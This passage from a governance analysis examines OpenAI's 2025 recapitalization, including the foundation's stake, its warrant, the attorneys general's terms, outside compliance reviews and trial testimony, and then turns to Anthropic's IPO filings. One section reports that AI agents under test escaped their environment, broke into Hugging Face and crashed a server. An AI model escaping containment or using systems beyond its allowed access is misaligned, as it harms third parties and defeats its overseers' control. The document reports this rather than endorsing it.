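None of these researchers studied a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. The shell company and bank experiments are the hardest to apply to AI developers because they concern owners whom nobody can name. AI developers generally announce who will hold the shares, and journalists can find the trustees. Outsiders more often lack access to the agreements that determine what the holder can do with the stake.

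A better register would not show the terms on which owners hold their shares. The British register records shareholdings in broad bands, such as more than 25% and up to 50%. A charity that owned 30% of a company outright would get the same entry as one that had bought its 30% with a loan from the company and would never receive a dividend. Checking the charities' identities would not reveal the difference, because each is who it claims to be.

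The finding about who picks and pays the auditor is more likely to carry over, since a developer's auditor also has a client who would prefer a particular answer. The effect probably won't be the same size, though. A large accounting firm has a reputation and a regulator to worry about, and American listed companies must let independent directors choose the auditor. On the other hand, a factory either exceeded its limit or didn't, while a developer with good lawyers can write terms that pay nothing even when an auditor finds they were applied correctly, as Paramount did.

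Random re-checks also need some adaptation, because the researchers in Gujarat and Indonesia could choose from hundreds of plants or villages, but only a handful of AI developers have made large promises of this kind. A re-checker would instead have to draw a random sample of payments, share transfers or refused requests for consent within each company and repeat the auditor's work on those.

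## An agreement supervised by attorneys general: OpenAI's nonprofit stake

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, do part of the checking of OpenAI's commitments. Companies usually choose their own auditors, but OpenAI did not choose the attorneys general, and they can take it to court. They examined its restructuring plan for more than a year and published some of the terms on which they let it go ahead.

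### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. Investors got a right to a limited amount of profit instead of ordinary shares. The limit was 100 times their original holding, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and anything above it would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

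In September 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it changed the plan in 2025 and left the nonprofit in charge. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion.

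The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The deal removed the caps on returns and gave every holder ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with the company, in exchange for their earlier ownership claims. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant that could bring it more shares after 15 years.

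### Power over the directors

Under the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares. As long as the foundation holds them, its board has the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that power "sole". Transformer's summary omits this difference, which may matter because other shareholders could also have some power to remove directors. Readers can check this in the company's charter, which Delaware keeps on public file.

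The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it can do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the mission in its charter;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue shares that vote on the election of directors, except for some Class B shares, such as those it issues in acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that does disproportionate harm to the Class N shares.

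Under the accounting rules on control, most of these would be only protective rights, though the right to appoint and remove directors is much stronger. None of them protects the foundation's financial interest. The company can issue ordinary shares without the foundation's consent, which would reduce its 26% stake. The foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, and the foundation would then lose its appointment right and vetoes.

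Formal power over directors means less when the same people sit on both boards. At closing, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also became directors of the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum requires one more director to serve only on the foundation's board within a year, which would still leave six of eight on both. Judith Bell, of the San Francisco Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the overlap "does not speak to independent decision-making". OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

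The safeguards against divided loyalty are modest. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, but the company's own compliance officer helps provide it. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides which directors count as independent. The terms on safety are firmer. Directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, and Kolter's committee can halt the release of a model.

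### What the company owes the foundation and the officials

OpenAI Group must give the foundation the staff, research, technology and other support it reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, a power that recipients of donations rarely have. The company also cannot end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent. But because the two boards overlap, the foundation may never ask for anything the company doesn't want to give.

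The company must also publish a report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". That wording lets the report omit the number of shares the foundation holds, any dividends it received and the free services it used.

Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff at least quarterly. The foundation must give the office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count. The memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so the office has roughly 21 days to study the plan and, if necessary, go to court.

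For those transactions, the attorney general can hire experts and charge the foundation the reasonable cost. This helps because a state office may not have people who can value an AI company. The right does not cover routine checks, such as whether the foundation got the staff it asked for. The foundation's charitable funds pay for the experts, although the company would often be the one that wanted the change.

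Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California Attorney General Bonta told Fortune that his office would therefore not oppose the plan in court. His statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), presented the concessions as a guarantee that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose.

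The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) overlap heavily with California's. Both include the power over directors, the safety committee, the second separate director and advance notice of major changes. The document is a press release, so it shows outsiders the conditions but not their exact legal wording. It also identifies the attorney general as someone who can complain for the public, because under Delaware law that office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity".

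Public records cover some of these terms much better than others.

| Term | What an outsider can check | What stays with the parties and the officials |
|---|---|---|
| Power to appoint directors | The charter and the published board lists | Discussions about who should serve |
| Written approvals | The charter's wording, where it sets them out | Requests, consents and refusals |
| Free staff and resources | Dealings with related organisations in the foundation's tax return | The agreement, and what the foundation asked for |
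| Second separate director | The published board lists | Any private ties to the company |
| Annual report | The report | The records behind it |
| Meetings, notices and experts | Little, unless an official discloses it | Dates, papers, advice and bills |
| Stake and warrant | Their year-end value in the tax return | The warrant contract |

Most of the terms that an outsider can check concern OpenAI's structure. People outside the company can't see whether it follows the terms on conduct, so they have to rely on officials to notice and act on breaches. Later evidence on whether OpenAI kept the terms comes mainly from reviewers and witnesses.

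### No required payout

Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's list sets a minimum for the foundation's grants. The memorandum also omits the 26% stake and the warrant, so other documents must set out those terms. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and AI resilience on the day of the deal. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) gives no deadline for the foundation to spend the money, and the attorneys general did not include the commitment in their published terms.

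The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity despite its name, so it is not subject to the rule that American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. On its $167 billion of holdings, that would come to more than $8 billion a year. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity, and raises concerns about some of the rules for both kinds of organisation.

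The foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to Slashdot, and made nearly three times that amount in grants that year, $41 million. It has since paid out several hundred million dollars of its $1 billion commitment, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the New York Times' findings.

### How the officials reviewed the price

Jennings's office hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. One of her stated aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. Her announcement does not give Moelis's valuation or its method, or state whether the bank formally judged the price fair. Outsiders cannot read Moelis's file, which would correspond to the trustee's valuation file in the Constellis case.

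California's memorandum is weaker evidence of a fair price than it may look. Bonta agreed not to object "in reliance on" OpenAI's statements, including its statement that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. In another clause, he is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told him. His office investigated for a year and a half, so it probably knew much more than that clause suggests, but anyone who cites the memorandum as proof of a fair price is still relying partly on OpenAI's own claim. The wording is more useful as a threat, because the promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts.

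OpenAI says independent financial advisers counselled the foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. It does not name the advisers or give their figures in that statement.

### The old claim against the new stake

Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on what it gave up. Let *V* be everything OpenAI will ever pay its owners, in today's money, and let *C* be the most that everyone other than the nonprofit could have received under the caps. Before the deal, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity and a right to all profits above the caps, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. Its claims before and after were then roughly

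$$\text{Old} = \max(0.02V,\; V-C)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{New} = 0.26V$$

The new stake is worth more than the old claim only while *V* is below *C*/0.74. The caps depended on private contracts, so *C* is uncertain. The financial columnist Matt Levine once estimated it at about $272 billion, and later fundraising could have increased it. The table uses his figure and a much higher one, and leaves out the warrant and any later share issues.

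| Total paid to owners | Old claim, caps of $272 billion | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation is far better off than before if OpenAI is modestly successful, but if OpenAI is very successful, the foundation has given up most of the money, almost regardless of the choice of cap.

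The large outcomes also affect what the old claim was worth on the day of the deal. If the caps added up to $370 billion and OpenAI was certain to pay out $500 billion, the old claim and the new stake would each be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI was instead equally likely to pay out nothing or $1 trillion, the average payout would still be $500 billion and the new stake would still average $130 billion, but the old claim would average $315 billion. A right to everything above a threshold is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, and OpenAI's future is unusually uncertain.

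### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Transformer reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued shortly before the deal closed that a transaction at fair market value would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. He thought the nonprofit was selling its claim on the future in which AGI goes well and the company makes trillions, and that "they shouldn't sell it cheap".

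OpenAI's answer is partly about timing, since the old claim would have paid little until investors had received their full capped returns, perhaps decades later. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The foundation also shares in any rise in value from the start, and the warrant adds to its stake if the company does extremely well. OpenAI says the foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. At closing the foundation held 26% and Microsoft held 27%, so this claim depends on the warrant, or on Microsoft's share falling through sales or in some other way.

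OpenAI also argued that it needed the recapitalization to raise enough capital for its mission. This is its best argument, since a claim on trillions of dollars is worth little if the company can't raise the money to earn them. Critics reply that only new investors needed uncapped shares, and that lifting the caps for existing investors was a gift to them.

The critics seem to me to have the stronger case on the published figures. The price looks low unless the caps added up to far more than $370 billion or the old structure really would have left the company badly short of money. Either is possible, and Moelis may have seen evidence for one of them. The officials probably did improve the terms. Not For Private Gain estimated the nonprofit's stake under the earlier plan at 9% to 19% of the company, based on a rumoured $30 billion, with no claim on profits above the caps.

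### The warrant

The foundation receives "significant additional equity" if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Growth of *g* a year multiplies a price by (1 + *g*)¹⁵, so the required rate is

$$g = 10^{1/15}-1 \approx 16.6\%$$

At 15% a year, the price would rise about eightfold and the warrant would bring nothing. If only the final price counts, a company that grows fast for 12 years and then slumps could also fall short.

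OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and adds that the foundation gets more equity the further the share price exceeds that price at expiry. This resembles a common arrangement in which the holder pays no cash and receives shares worth its profit. If the warrant covers *W* shares at a set price *K*, and the final price is *S*, the holder then gets

$$W\left(1-\frac{K}{S}\right)$$

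If *K* were ten times the starting price, the foundation would get nothing at a tenfold rise, a sixth of the *W* shares at a twelvefold rise, and half at a twentyfold rise.

OpenAI has not published *W*, which Transformer also noticed. It has not published the contract either, so outsiders do not know:

- the exact price the shares have to beat, and the date on which the company measures it;
- whether the foundation must pay for the shares;
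- whether *W* grows when the company issues new shares;
- what happens to the warrant if someone buys the company, or it merges, before the 15 years are up;
- whether the foundation can sell the warrant.

The two public descriptions of the condition differ slightly. *Our structure* gives a share price, but Taylor wrote of "a valuation milestone". The difference matters because a company that sells new shares becomes more valuable even if its share price stays the same.

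The tax return allows a rough guess at *W*. It lists the foundation's rights to further shares, which 凤凰网 describes as warrants, at $26.8 billion. Under the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to value options, a 15-year right to buy a share at ten times today's price is worth between 21% and 51% of today's price, assuming annual volatility of 40% to 60% and an interest rate of 4%. On that basis, $26.8 billion implies a warrant over roughly 10% to 24% of the company. The valuers may have used a different method, so this range is only a rough guide.

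Even if the share price rose twentyfold and the company issued no other shares, the foundation would own only 29% to 34% of OpenAI, which would then be worth about $10 trillion. Under the old structure, with caps of up to $1 trillion, the foundation would have been entitled to at least 90% of that value.

### Dilution since the deal

OpenAI keeps raising money, so the 26% figure is out of date. If the company issues new shares that make up 10% of the enlarged total and the foundation buys none, the foundation's stake falls to 26% × 0.9, or 23.4%. Its power to appoint directors does not change.

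OpenAI recently raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). If all of that money went into new shares, investors received about 14% of the company and the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. That stake would still have been worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion when the recapitalization closed, because the share price had risen. The proposed US government stake would also dilute the foundation if OpenAI issued new shares for it.

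### No public prospectus yet

A prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, would answer many of these questions. It would give the number of shares in each class and their rights, the largest holders, and probably the terms of the warrant. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft with the SEC in June 2026 but disclosed no terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026).

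OpenAI has since postponed its listing. In September, Estrada's *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reported that Altman would not rush to go public. By December, the target had moved to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carried a Wall Street Journal report, still described the listing only as "potential".

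Until then, the best regular public record is the nonprofit's yearly tax return. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024 follows the standard format, in which a charity describes its mission and its largest programmes by expense. The press did not get the 2025 return, the first to include the new stake, until December 2026, eleven months after the year ended.

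## Outside reviews and sworn testimony on OpenAI's compliance

The attorneys general can question OpenAI's leaders about the 2025 terms, but everyone else has to work from announcements, tax forms and court transcripts. The fullest review of this kind came in September 2026 from Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign against the restructuring. Five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed it. They had a settled view of the deal before they started. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) had called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, though much better than the company's first plan.

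### How the reviewers graded the terms

The reviewers took twenty terms one by one, looked for public evidence on each, and gave a verdict with a short explanation.

| Verdict | Number | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; Class N control; unchanged mission; published charter; the safety committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets kept in California; written approvals; the safety committee's status; its chair's role; meetings with officials; 21 days' notice; directors' training |
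| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions based only on the mission; free staff and resources; a majority of independent directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance rules and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second separate director; annual report |

"Presumed compliant" means that the reviewers knew of no breach but had little or no public evidence of compliance. For example, they presumed that OpenAI's leaders were meeting the attorneys general, although nothing about the meetings is public. They also presumed that the safety committee still had its contractual right to approve the company's actions, but OpenAI has never published the terms of that right.

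The presumption is stronger for some terms than for others. OpenAI must give notice before a change of control, and a sale would be hard to hide, so the lack of news of one is decent evidence that it has not broken this term. But if the directors skipped their yearly training, probably nobody outside the company would find out.

The reviewers did not always give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. They marked its promise of three independent board committees "uncertain" after finding no public confirmation that the committees exist. They do not define their labels, but they comment that nobody would expect public confirmation of the training, which suggests that they count missing confirmation against OpenAI where a company would normally publish something.

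Four of the five clear passes concern OpenAI's structure or its published documents. The fifth, on halting releases, concerns how the foundation has used its powers, and it rests on testimony from a lawsuit. Without that testimony, the reviewers would presumably have had to guess about this term too.

Even the published documents are open to dispute. *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, published by The Conversation, quotes the nonprofit's 2023 mission statement as describing AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Fortune (2026) reported that Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed that "safely" was missing from the next tax return, which covered 2024 and came out in November 2025. Other critics accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The reviewers found that OpenAI had complied with the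 term on its mission because it had announced no change to the mission since the restructuring. That term covers only changes made by the recapitalization, so OpenAI could drop the word from its tax return and still comply.

### What happens if silence earns nothing

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. Companies got no credit for keeping a promise if they didn't disclose that they had. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which may partly reflect a reluctance to discuss security.

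On the 2025 terms, OpenAI passed 13 of 20 if a presumption counts as a pass, and five if only public evidence counts. Neither total is a good summary, because most of the terms that outsiders can't check are about conduct.

A rubric lets other people repeat the scoring and compare companies, whereas the reviewers' verdicts depend more on judgement and apply to terms that only OpenAI has accepted. But a rubric based on disclosure rewards companies for what they write about themselves, so a company could score well by carefully describing a trust that never pays anyone.

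### The directors on both boards

The boards of OpenAI's foundation and company overlapped more in the summer of 2026 than when the deal closed. In July, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, so nine of the foundation's ten directors were also directors of the company. Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, was still the exception.

The memorandum required the foundation to have one more director who sat only on its board by late October. The foundation had not yet appointed one when the reviewers reported, but on 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published around the first anniversary of the deal, called this "the bare minimum" and complained that it came at the last minute. That seems harsh, since the appointment came about seven weeks early. The campaigners are right that it made little difference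 to the balance of votes, because nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards. They concluded overall that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

The company's board must also have a majority of independent directors. Altman is the only one of its nine members who works in OpenAI's management, so eight could count as independent. But Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of the nine:

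- Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers.

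If any such tie disqualified a director, only three of the nine would be independent. The memorandum lets the company's board decide what disqualifies a director, so the verdict of "potentially noncompliant" mostly reflects disagreement with a definition that OpenAI may choose. The outside ties would matter more if OpenAI didn't disclose how its directors handle them, and the reviewers found no public details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

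### Staff, and a services agreement nobody has seen

The company must provide the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs. The contract governing this support, the Support and Services Agreement, is not public, so the reviewers looked for signs of the support itself. They found no evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The safety committee consists of part-time board members. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the deal, and those hires worked on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive when the review came out.

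This is good evidence that oversight was understaffed, but weaker evidence that the company broke the term. If the foundation's board never asked for investigators or engineers, the company may have complied in full while the safety committee worked without help. The requests, if there were any, would settle the question. A figure for the staff time the company supplied would also help, and the reviewers asked OpenAI to publish one.

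### A billion dollars a year

The foundation, which had been nearly dormant, announced in March 2026 that it would grant at least $1 billion over the following year. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when it set up the for-profit business. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and granted $7.6 million.

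The foundation's planned giving of $1 billion is only about 0.5% of its stake, which the reviewers valued at close to $200 billion. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it committed when the deal closed. The reviewers find this pace odd because Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which would make money matter most in the next few years.

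The slow start has reasonable explanations. A funder with a handful of new employees would struggle to spend many billions well in its first year, and it would have to sell many OpenAI shares to raise the money. The reviewers also credited the foundation with choosing areas that fit the mission and hiring qualified people to run them. If giving is still near $1 billion in 2028, these explanations will be much less convincing.

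The reviewers also question whether the foundation or the company should be paying. In June, the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses, but OpenAI's contribution came from its foundation. If the company would otherwise have paid, the grant saved the company money and added nothing to what the public received. An outsider who counted only grant totals would still record it as a public benefit.

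The proposed 5% stake for the US government raises the same problem on a much larger scale. The reviewers noted that OpenAI had not clarified whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly the foundation's. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake is worth about $43 billion. If the company issued new shares for free, all owners would lose value in proportion to their stakes, including about $9.5 billion for the foundation. If the shares came from the foundation, it alone would lose the full $43 billion.

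Financial figures also can't show whether the foundation's control of the company does any good. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf cautioned in WTOP News that tax forms are not suited to measuring this, because it is equally important whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as its founders intended.

### Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued the company, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. Directors testified under oath at the trial in May 2026, and some of their testimony is relevant to the terms.

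Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that the committee's requests for more information had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the foundation has used any of its powers over the company. It is limited because Kolter chairs the committee and was describing his own work, and the reviewers had no details of when or why the committee used its power. Still, the company's records could have contradicted him, and a false answer under oath would have been risky.

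Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that it was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization". He said the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". The reviewers saw this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders think of the foundation as a donor rather than an overseer. Six months earlier, when he announced the restructuring, Taylor had written that the foundation "controls the for-profit business".

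The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the question was about research staff and a body can control a company without doing research. But Taylor's answer fits the hiring record, since the foundation recruited people to make grants and apparently nobody to monitor the company.

The lawsuit also forced OpenAI to hand over documents about its directors' other businesses. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, uses them to describe a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held Cerebras shares. It also cites Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI. It calls this self-dealing, but a director's stake in a supplier does not show that OpenAI paid too much. If OpenAI did overpay, the foundation, with its stake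 of roughly 22%, would lose about $220 million before tax for every $1 billion of overpayment, and none of that would appear as a missed payment to charity.

### The Hugging Face attack and the rule on safety decisions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviewers treated the attack as a test of the term that requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. They cited OpenAI's own account, in which staff on 27 June linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later.

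The reviewers may have gone a little too far in marking the term "potentially noncompliant". As the California Attorney General worded it, the term requires the company's charter to contain a rule that directors ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety issues, and the charter does contain it. Whether directors broke the rule depends on what they considered. The attack is strong evidence of bad decisions, but staff can make bad decisions without any director weighing profit against safety. It is also not public whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings.

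The reviewers make a stronger point about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework and adopt new safeguards. It also said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

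### The first annual mission report

OpenAI had not published a mission report when the reviewers finished. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the deal closed, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The directors of a public benefit corporation decide what to report about its benefits and harms, according to The Conversation.

The reviewers asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, including the resources it gives the safety committee, how directors manage their two sets of duties, and whether the foundation would keep its power over the board after a stock market listing. The topics do not include the size of the foundation's stake or the terms of its warrant, so a report that covered all eight could still leave the public unable to work out what the foundation owns.

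### What California sued over

In a press release from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition urged Attorney General Bonta to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI" before the company went public. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the suit concerned the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the lawsuit claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and neither concerns the foundation's stake, its grants or the price of the restructuring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

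In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If he is right, outsiders have less reason to rely on official supervision. The reviewers presumed that regular meetings with his office were taking place, but an official who can't get answers with a subpoena may not learn much from a meeting.

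OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

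Bonta also named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, although his office is responsible for protecting its charitable assets. The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents roughly 80 times. If a court counted each time as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $400,000. Having to give up profits could cost the defendants far more. The foundation would pay any order against it from charitable funds, and as a shareholder it would also bear part of any loss to the company.

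## Securities filings: Anthropic's fund, trust and founder pledges

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has published a prospectus. It filed its Form S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026, amended it in November, and filed the final prospectus on 19 November, the day its shares began trading on Nasdaq. The shares sold for $83 each in the offering, and Zinner reports that they closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading.

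### What a listing makes checkable

A listed company has to publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes the third-quarter results that Anthropic added to its filing in November. Revenue was $17.0 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. For the first half of the year, Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the S-1 for his newsletter thezvi, explains that $72 billion of this came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. A promise to share net profits would have paid nothing for those six months, even though investors valued the company far more highly than before. Anthropic's main promises are of shares, so accounting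 losses like this affect them less.

Anthropic's table of major holders shows that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has irrevocable proxies over 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These funds are charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants. The proxies let Amodei vote the shares even though the charities own them. The shares were worth about $384 million at the offer price. They carry well under 0.1% of the votes, so the arrangement makes little difference to Anthropic, but a list of shareholders' names would not have revealed it.

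A company must also attach its charter and important contracts as exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attached 33. Exhibits let outsiders check a summary against the actual wording, which OpenAI's critics cannot do with its warrant.

After the listing, directors, senior officers and holders of more than 10% must report their trades, usually within two business days. The SEC's *Form 4* (2026) for Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, records that he used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each on 27 November and sold them the same day for about $75 million. He had sold nothing in the offering, so the prospectus was out of date on this point within eight days. Intentional misstatements on the form are federal crimes. Gifts of shares also go on this form, so outsiders can see when a founder who is a director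 or senior officer gives shares away, though not always who received them.

People who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe the weaknesses of its promises accurately. The fund's intended beneficiaries, such as workers hoping for a payment, can't sue on this basis because they haven't bought shares. A statement that leaves a decision to the board also remains true whatever the board decides.

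### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the trust general authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorized seats on the board. Financial Express reports that the trust is meant to have five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and in October the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs.

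*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes a board of seven seats just before the listing. Holders of ordinary shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elected the other four. The founders' new share now has a majority of the votes in the election of every director outside the trust's group. If the board keeps seven seats, the founders can fill the remaining three, including the one investors used to fill. Mowshowitz calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others, so it is worth checking the charter's rule for each seat before counting on all four.

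The trust was slow to gain a board majority and soon lost it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a discussion of an earlier charter, quotes a schedule under which the trust would receive its full number of seats by 24 May 2027, or earlier if the company raised $6 billion. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four appointees, resigned in May. By 7 October the trust had not replaced him, as loops pointed out, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and the trust had gone about five months without the majority it was entitled to. The charter let the chief executive break ties.

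The trust could have closed the gap by appointing someone, so the gap is not evidence that the company blocked it. It does show that a verifier should compare the list of current directors with the charter.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some governance rules. Financial Express reports that the company expects to use one exemption, so its nominating committee will include people who are not independent directors. Its audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors.

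### How seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes

The founders hold their special Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Its weight adjusts to the number of other votes, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. With *A* for the votes that Class A shares carry, the Class F share has

$$F = \frac{0.501}{0.499}\,A \approx 1.004A$$

If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the founders' share gains slightly more than a billion votes. New investors therefore cannot dilute it.

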